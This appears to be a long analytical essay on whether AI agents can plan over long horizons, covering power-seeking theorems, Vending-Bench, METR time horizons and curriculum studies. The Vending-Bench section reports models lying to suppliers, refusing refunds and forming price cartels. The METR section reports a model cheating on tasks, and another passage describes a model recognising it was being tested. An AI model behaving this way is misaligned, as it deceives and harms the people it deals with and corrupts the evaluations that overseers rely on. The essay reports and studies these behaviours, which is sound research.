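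According to Myers and colleagues, researchers usually test planning and hierarchical methods on the same tasks used in training, so how well these methods extend beyond them is mostly unmeasured. They add that nobody has established why hierarchical agents often beat single-level agents with the same data. The subgoals may help the agent explore during training, or the hierarchy may exploit the structure of distances. If the second explanation is right, a single network with consistent distances could do equally well without separate levels.

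### Money as a waypoint for many goals

Another of Christiano's candidates is to acquire money or other flexible influence now and decide later how to use it. Money is useful for many goals. The shop would need it to open a second branch or to survive a bad winter, so the agent can start saving in September without knowing which it will face.

Christiano's version works backwards from the deadline. An agent that can plan competently up to 100 days ahead has a goal 10,000 days away. Today it acquires resources, and tomorrow it follows a policy for a goal 9,999 days away, which will presumably acquire resources again. It repeats this until 100 days remain, when it can pursue the goal using the planning skill it learned in training and the resources it has collected.

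An agent that only tries to end each hour with more money than it had at the start could be rich after a year, even though it never plans more than an hour ahead. Someone who sees only the growing bank balance may mistake it for an agent with a long-range plan.

The substitute fails when the quickest way to get money now works against the distant goal. Suppose a customer asks for a $30 refund and, if satisfied, would bring in $300 of profit over the winter. Refusing saves the agent $30 this evening but leaves it $270 worse off by spring. An agent that values only cash will also leave its shelves empty before a busy weekend, because stocking them costs money today. To handle either case well, it needs to count goodwill and stock as resources too, which requires some idea of what they will be worth later.

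### The theorem on keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) gives a mathematical argument that resources are useful for most goals. For environments with a finite number of states, it defines the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Their result on keeping options open compares two actions. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy of all those available after the second, and the second action can't be undone. Then, for most ways of distributing rewards over states, the first action leaves the agent with at least as much power. It also tends to be optimal.

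For example, the shop agent can sign an exclusive contract that leads to outcome A, or stay independent and later choose between B, C and D. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. A is the best outcome in 6 of them, and B, C or D is in the other 18. Staying independent is therefore optimal in three quarters of the cases, even though we assumed nothing about what the agent wants.

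Staying independent is less often the best choice, however, if its rewards arrive later. Suppose the values are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that B, C and D arrive ten steps later than A. With γ at 0.9, the delay reduces their value to 35% of what it was, and staying independent is best in only 26% of cases instead of 75%. The theorem holds for every discount factor only because the futures it compares match in timing. When they don't match, an agent that discounts heavily may have good reason to take the contract.

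A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only optimal policies. An optimal policy already accounts for every later consequence, at its discounted value, so the theorem assumes the foresight that pursuing money was supposed to replace. It explains why a far-sighted agent would usually want resources, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on one-hour tasks would collect them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not assume that the decision-maker is optimal. It requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. This covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, though the agent must still foresee those outcomes to some extent.

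Both results also count all possible goals equally. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, and training may favour goals for which extra resources are useless. If a short-sighted agent hoards money, the more likely reasons are that its training tasks rewarded it for money or that it learned from human text that money is worth having.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, the best-known test of AI agents in business, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed it partly to test whether models can acquire capital. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent couldn't get its goods into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. It sent an email headed "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination" when the daily fee continued.

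Every model had runs that failed in similar ways. According to The Decoder, an agent would typically misjudge its situation, such as by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then get stuck in a loop or give up. This happened regardless of how much text the model could take in at once. A longer planning horizon wouldn't have helped, because the agents were mistaken about their current situation.

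Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The table gives average results as of September 2026, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The conduct described was observed in these runs and in the Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location.

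| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

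The best models clearly stay coherent for the whole year, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not do reliably, but it is less clear that they look far ahead. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate and find good prices, neither of which requires much foresight. The simulation does include problems that an agent can prepare for, such as late deliveries and suppliers that go out of business, but a spare supplier and a few weeks' stock are enough for most of them.

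There is also a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based method of inventory control. Such rules can be as simple as reordering whenever stock falls below a set level.

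Much of the misconduct looks like the pursuit of short-term profit. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 falsely told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. A lie like this saves money on the next order. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

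The prompt made the bank balance the goal itself, so this doesn't prove that agents seek resources whatever their goal. Misconduct isn't reliably profitable either. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, although Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. To test Christiano's candidate, researchers would have to give an agent some other distant goal, leave money out of the instructions, and see whether it saved up anyway.

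The simulation can also mislead because models may recognise it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it ranked twelfth. Its low score may reflect its suspicions more than its ability to plan.

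Real businesses don't have this problem, and agents have done worse at running them. The AI shopkeeper in the first phase of Anthropic's office experiment lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a larger trial. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help.

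All fifteen businesses lost money. Averaging the individual results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page gives a loss per business of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra came first with no sales, while Claude's businesses made eleven.

Over 77 hours, the agent that kept its cash had the best result. Over a year, the ranking could easily reverse. A business that never sells anything will eventually run out of money, while one that spends on advertising and finds customers may earn back what it spent. An agent trained on 77-hour tasks and scored on its closing balance could learn to keep the money and do nothing.

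## Making fewer errors per step

An agent can also finish longer tasks by making fewer mistakes. Suppose the shop agent counts the stock by following a fixed checklist, and one miscounted shelf spoils the count. If it miscounts less often, or notices its mistakes and recounts, it can correctly count the stock of a bigger shop. Its execution length grows, but its planning horizon doesn't, because the checklist already specifies each step.

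### How step accuracy limits the length of a task

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. If any error ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is p^n. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

A step accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. When step accuracy is close to 100%, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can go about ten times as far. On a test of single steps, improving from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

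People often need better odds than a coin flip. Replacing 0.5 with another success rate s gives ln s / ln p, and the length shrinks quickly as s rises:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs an error. Repair can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent with 99% step accuracy catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes in time, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent reaches 693 steps instead of 69. Whether it can do this depends on the mistake. The shop agent can fix a miscount by recounting the shelf, but it can't easily get out of a ten-year lease.

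### Testing execution alone

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, the model only had to carry out the plan.

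The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would not have reached that point until turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

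The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition by itself, so a wrong earlier total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. A possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, so after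 a page of wrong sums it will most likely write another.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. This may be because reinforcement learning trains them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, or because their reasoning didn't use their earlier answers. Models that didn't reason did better when the history was removed, but prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

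Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. The last column of this table gives the step accuracy that each result would imply under the formula.

| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
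|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could add the numbers for five times as many words as Claude 4 Sonnet, although the implied step accuracies of these 2025 models differ by only 0.04 percentage points. The test is lenient in one way, because a model can add the numbers in any order and split the sum into parts. It is also stricter than most work, because a mistake counts as an error even if the model later corrects it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated housework and online shopping.

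Like the 64 unrelated multiplications, even 2,176 correct additions require no foresight.

### A million moves without an error

If mistakes in the context cause more mistakes, an engineer can keep earlier mistakes out by giving each step to a fresh copy of the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

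Leading models of the time usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and almost never with many more. Meyerson and colleagues solved it for 20 disks with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives a written strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the arrangement that results.
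2. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Further copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The software passes the winning arrangement on to the next step.

Suppose each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

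p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

On answers of ordinary length, GPT-4.1-mini made an error about once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the error rate falls to about one in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would give the same chance over a billion moves.

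The system has to vote on small steps for this to work. If each copy made 10,000 moves between votes, only about one answer in 22,000 would be correct at every move, so a vote would rarely include two correct answers. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on the final sum of a long list.

Voting also relies on the copies making different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of these shared mistakes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so discarding them removed some of the shared mistakes.

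*LEAD* (2026) isolates steps without voting in one of its baselines, called atomic decomposition. The model receives only the current state and returns one move and the next state. This removes errors that build up through the context, but if the model returns a wrong state, all later moves still build on it.

### Why the million moves involve no foresight

Looking ahead helps in the Towers of Hanoi because the best first move depends on where the largest disk has to go, and that disk doesn't move until more than half a million moves later. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk should go to the spare peg first.

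In MAKER, the written strategy supplies the plan. Each copy of the model applies a rule to the current arrangement, so its planning horizon is a single move, and running a million copies in sequence doesn't lengthen it. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate the ability to carry out instructions from the insight needed to come up with them. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, but this is weak evidence of foresight because many textbooks contain the puzzle's solution.

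Voting can increase errors on decisions that need foresight. Suppose that 60% of the shop agent's copies choose a bulk order for the discount, and only 40% reject it because it would cause a cash shortage in January. If voting continues until one option leads by three votes, the chance of the right decision falls from 40% to 23%. Voting amplifies the copies' most common answer, so the steps need to be small enough that this answer is the right one.

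### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely come with a written strategy or steps of equal size, which makes step accuracy hard to measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which uses human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines, the curve has the form

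probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the probability is one half. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR hires are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish it much sooner.

This table combines figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

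| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the suite had too few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, it could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

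METR published a new version with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports METR's main findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

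The update also included work that requires judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does reliability explain the longer time horizons?

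The time horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If every task were a chain of similar steps, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.011% could account for all of this growth, with no improvement in planning. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that smaller and smaller gains in step accuracy can keep doubling the length of task a model completes.

METR's results for individual tasks suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On an earlier version of the suite, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on all six attempts at about a third, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, it would succeed about half the time on every task of roughly that length, and it would pass all six attempts at a task only 1.6% of the time. An agent that fails the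 same task every time probably lacks a skill the task needs or keeps choosing the wrong approach, and the formula doesn't describe either kind of error.

A long time horizon doesn't require much foresight. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The agent must remember a lot, but it can discover each problem as it comes up.

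### Criticisms of the measure

Some critics accept the trend but question the individual figures. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

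*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's results depend too much on the shape of the fitted curve and on a handful of long tasks, so a model that gets a few of those tasks right by luck can appear to be a large advance.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may also not always be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

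The most far-reaching criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's estimate for its real work was about 12 minutes.

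Naam used a separate index of AI capabilities to extend METR's chart, which adds uncertainty, and some of researchers' requests may be impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rate matters as well as the length of the task, because an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than one in five ordinary requests.

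### What long runs by many agents show

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, their combined time was 880,000 hours, or about a century. But no agent can have worked for more than 88 hours, and many may have worked much less.

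The run shows that a group of agents can complete a very large and difficult project. It doesn't by itself show extrapolation, because laboratories rarely publish how long their training tasks last. If the agents were trained on progressively longer tasks, they may already have practised on ones lasting several days. Even if their longest training task took an hour, they could have done the project as a series of one-hour jobs.

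Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to repair errors. A program can check a formal proof line by line, as one did with OpenAI's published proof. If agents use such a program while they work, a mistake takes time to fix but need not ruin the result. They can then do better than the formula predicts, because it assumes that errors are never repaired. A shop has no program that can check in September whether a bulk order will turn out well.

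Foresight would have mattered most in choosing the approach, since an agent may have to commit to one long before anyone can tell whether it works. Who made that choice is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the central idea, the agents' role was closer to carrying out a plan than it would otherwise seem.

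OpenAI describes a similar division of labor in its own research. Agents carry out tasks under human direction, and people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Notes, summaries and division of labour

Saved notes, like the summaries in Reasoning Cache, let an agent carry a long project from one session to the next. An 88-hour project might be split into 88 one-hour sessions, each resembling an ordinary training task.

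Notes can also substitute for foresight. If the shop agent writes down in September that a payment is due on 12 January, it doesn't need to remember the date for four months, as long as it reads its calendar on the right morning. It needed foresight at most when it decided that the date was worth recording.

An error in an agent's notes does more harm than an error confined to one session. If the agent records that a delivery arrived when it didn't, every later session starts from a false stock figure. MAKER avoids this by having copies of a model vote on the state of the puzzle before passing it on, but most notes have no single correct wording for the copies to agree on.

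Dividing a task also helps by containing errors. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step job in one go. If it instead splits the job into ten parts of 100 steps and tests each part before starting the next, each part succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent can repeat the ones that fail. If the test always catches a bad part, the job is almost certain to succeed with about 11% more work, even though the agent's step accuracy hasn't changed.

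This gain depends on having a reliable test for each part and on someone knowing how to divide the job. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the division was given, and they describe finding a good one automatically as an open problem. In a large group of agents, one coordinator might plan the work for thousands of others. The group can then plan only as far ahead as that coordinator can, and adding workers doesn't change this.

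## Whether methods that work at trained lengths also work at longer ones

Christiano gave a reason, independent of how agents plan, to expect them to succeed on tasks longer than those they were trained on. If developers gradually lengthen the training tasks, training may favour ways of reasoning that extend to even longer tasks.

### The selection argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some ways of reasoning that work over short spans also work over longer ones, and some don't.
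2. Training on growing spans weeds out those that fail at each new length.
3. The ways of reasoning that remain have therefore worked at several lengths in a row.
4. A way of reasoning that has kept working as the span grew will probably work when it grows again.

The fourth step is the weakest, and it depends on which methods a model could have learned. Suppose 10% of the candidate methods work at any length, and each of the others has a 50% chance of failing each time the task length grows tenfold. Training starts with one-second tasks and lengthens them tenfold six times, to about twelve days. By then, 88% of the surviving methods work at any length, and a randomly chosen survivor has a 94% chance of passing the next tenfold increase. But if no candidate works at every length, that chance stays at 50%, however many increases the survivor has passed.

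Training also can't remove a method for a flaw that hasn't yet caused a failure. An agent that runs a shop and ignores the end date of its lease will do well on every run that ends before that date. The policy that Myers and colleagues altered to fail at H + 1 steps is an extreme case. And when a method does fail, training may patch it instead of replacing it. The agent could learn a special rule for five-minute tasks and then fail again at fifty minutes.

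There is some evidence that reinforcement learning does work by selecting among strategies a model already has. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions by Qwen models before and after training and finds that training changes how often a model uses its existing strategies. Training can also suppress strategies that other tasks need, which is a problem for Christiano's argument. In a ten-minute task, for example, the shop agent gains nothing by recording what it promised each supplier. If training on short tasks removes this habit, later training on tasks that last for months has to restore it.

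Christiano also put the argument in terms of ratios. Training that works at every scale from one second to one month has covered a factor of about 2.6 million, and extending it to two years adds only a factor of 24.

This is reassuring only if equal ratios are about equally difficult. Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks suggests that they aren't. Running the shop for two years instead of a month also includes a full cycle of seasons and perhaps a lease renewal, neither of which would occur in a month of training.

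Christiano did not consider the argument conclusive. He imagined a system that was trained on human judgments of its results after one week and still did well when people judged its results after one year. Even then, he saw a significant chance that it would not keep working indefinitely.

### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

Ngo's main objection was that a task usually becomes a different task when it gets longer. Reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. An AI can increase someone's knowledge in ten minutes by telling them things, but over a year it might have to do original research.

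Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making it over a year, but said the shorter task is almost useless. Developers will therefore want to train on longer tasks. Useful tasks involve preparing for the future and acquiring flexible resources, so Christiano expected any task long enough to be useful to resemble even longer ones.

Ngo also argued that short tasks don't determine how an agent will extend what it learned. Suppose an agent earns full marks for lowering reported crime for an hour. Over a year, it might try to prevent crime or to discourage people from reporting it, and its training may not favour either approach.

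Ngo thought that agents would more likely come to handle long tasks by learning to follow instructions in general. Simulated tasks and human text could supply enough examples to teach this, and the agent could then follow an instruction about next year. Christiano replied that the same training could equally teach an agent to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly, and that a year-long task would be just as unfamiliar to either kind of agent.

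Ngo came to find this broader kind of generalisation more plausible than separate extensions of each task, but objected that Christiano relied heavily on an idea of "natural" generalisation that nobody had worked out.

An instruction also gives the agent only a goal. An agent that sincerely tries to make the shop profitable by next year still has to know which orders to place in September. Ngo's proposal is therefore mostly about what an agent will try to do over a year, and leaves open whether it will be able to do it.

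Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how practical it is to train on long-run results. Ngo considered selection by long-run results weak because it is so slow. Developers mostly improve systems through deliberate design and through trial and error over days or weeks. Christiano thought 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was a realistic amount of data. He put the odds at close to even that feedback over usefully long spans would be far too expensive for training.

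### Earning money and predicting

The example of earning money supports Ngo's view over short spans and Christiano's over longer ones. Suppose the shop takes six weeks to order a product, receive it, sell it and win a repeat customer. A 100-minute task contains no complete cycle, so the agent can raise its score by selling everything on the shelves and ordering nothing. A six-month task contains about four cycles, and an agent that does well over four can probably manage eight. But when the shop's five-year lease comes up for renewal, the agent again faces a decision that its training didn't include.

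Christiano named day trading as an exception. A trader's holdings have a market price at every moment, and that price already reflects what other people expect to happen later. The price gives the trader the kind of value estimate that other agents have to learn, whereas the shop has no market price for its customers' goodwill.

Ngo thought prediction was the example most likely to extend to longer lengths, but added that this depends on what the system predicts. Prediction has the advantage that near and distant forecasts don't conflict. A better forecast of tomorrow's sales never makes next year's forecast worse, whereas the quickest way for a shop to have more cash tomorrow can leave it with less next year.

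Different facts matter at different distances into the future. Tomorrow's drink sales depend largely on the weather, while sales in three years depend on tastes and competitors. Forecasts can lose accuracy with distance and still be informative, as in the simulations of Lee and colleagues. Predictive skill can therefore extend to longer horizons but become too weak to guide a decision.

### Agents trained on longer tasks

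Four recent studies of language-model agents bear on the dispute. *KLong* used growing time limits. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harder tasks and in unfamiliar environments. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on sequences of related tasks. Du and colleagues started training near the end of each task and moved the starting point earlier. The table gives the lengths used in each study.

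| Study | Longest span in reinforcement learning | Span in testing |
|---|---|---|
| *KLong* | 2, then 4, then 6 hours | No limit given in the main text; a full task can take over 12 hours |
| Xi and colleagues | 5 to 30 turns, depending on the environment | Up to 20 turns |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 tasks in a row (8-billion-parameter model) | 8 tasks in a row |
| Du and colleagues | 50 turns for household tasks, 15 for shopping | No longer test reported |

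KLong's main task is to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by writing and running code, and another language model grades its work. The agent scored 57.3% after training with a two-hour limit, 58.7% with four hours and 62.6% with six. It improved as its training tasks got longer, which fits the second step of Christiano's argument. But each later stage also added more training, which could explain part of the improvement.

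KLong's training horizon is also longer than those limits suggest. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the agent to imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cut into overlapping pieces that fit into its context. This raised the average length of a test run from 1.5 to 8.9 hours and the agent's score from 38.6% to 55.9%, a much larger gain than reinforcement learning added later. So the agent was already working for more than six hours on average before reinforcement learning began. It may have learned to do so from Claude's examples, but the main text doesn't give their length.

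Reinforcement learning also improved KLong's results slightly on other benchmarks. With it, KLong fixed 314 of 500 software bugs instead of 304, and solved 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks instead of 7. The paper describes both kinds of task as about a tenth as long as its main ones, so these results don't show that the gains extend to longer tasks.

Xi and colleagues provide better evidence on whether skills carry over to a different task. They divided the tasks in five environments into easy and hard ones according to how often an untrained model succeeded. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on only the easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. In a game about crafting items, training on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 16% to 47.4%, and further training on hard tasks raised it to 64%. Training on hard tasks alone gave 57.3%. On the hard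 shopping tasks, however, the model did better after training on hard tasks alone than after training on easy tasks and then hard ones.

Skills carried over much less well to other environments. Training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score by 15 to 65 points in the environment it trained in, depending on which one that was. In the others, the average change ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 3. After training in a simple grid world, the model's shopping score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The first result is encouraging if running a shop for a year is more like a hard version of running it for an hour, but Ngo's pessimism is justified if the two differ as much as shopping differs from a grid world.

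Neither result provides much evidence about whether the methods work at longer lengths. The test limit of 20 turns was higher than the training limit in four of the five environments, but the agents may not have needed the extra turns. After training on easy tasks in the grid world, a smaller model used 4.2 turns on average instead of 10.8.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test of length. In one of their games, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. It has four controls, labelled A to D, but doesn't know which direction each one moves it. The directions stay the same throughout a sequence of tasks, and after each task the agent writes itself a hint for the next. Training rewards the agent for its results on both the current task and later ones, so exploring early can increase its total reward.

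Training raised success on the first task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. In sequences of eight tasks on larger maps, the trained agent again did better on later tasks. A larger model showed the same pattern when it inferred equations from data, controlled simulated systems and looked for cheap routes.

Doubling the number of tasks makes the agent act for longer, but it may not require the agent to plan further ahead. Once the agent has worked out what the controls do, it can use the same hint for task 4 and task 8. A stricter test would use a choice whose best answer depends on how many tasks are left. Suppose trying out a new supplier costs the shop agent $100 today and saves $20 on every later order. The agent would lose $40 if three more orders were to come, but gain $40 if there were seven. An agent that kept its habits from four-order sequences would turn the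 supplier down in both cases.

The transfer to other kinds of task is also hard to interpret. After training only on the lake game, the agent improved at simulated computer-terminal tasks, but it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because the tasks in a sequence had little to do with each other. The improvement probably didn't come from using lessons from earlier tasks.

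Du and colleagues' method resembles Christiano's growing spans. They could have tested whether the model's skill extends to lengths longer than those it trained on by fixing the starting point and measuring how far beyond it the model still succeeded, but they report no such test in the main text.

The results show how selection can narrow behaviour. The study counted how many different situations eight attempts from the same starting point reached after a few actions. On shopping tasks, the average fell from 4.1 to 2.2 during the backward stage. A second stage, in which the model explored from the original start, initially raised it to 6.7. In a version without the study's method of assigning credit, adding this stage raised success from 68.8% to 74.7%. A curriculum that only lengthens the path to a known solution may therefore remove alternatives that the agent will need later.

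### What varied training selects for

Developers can vary the kinds of tasks as well as their length. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments.

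Suppose training covers 100 environments equally. A trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1% of attempts, while a general strategy can earn it in all of them. If the environments also differ in length, a strategy that works at many lengths has the same advantage over one that works at a single length. But training selects only for performance at the lengths it includes. If those run from one minute to six hours, a strategy that works at all of them earns the same reward whether or not it would fail on a year-long task.

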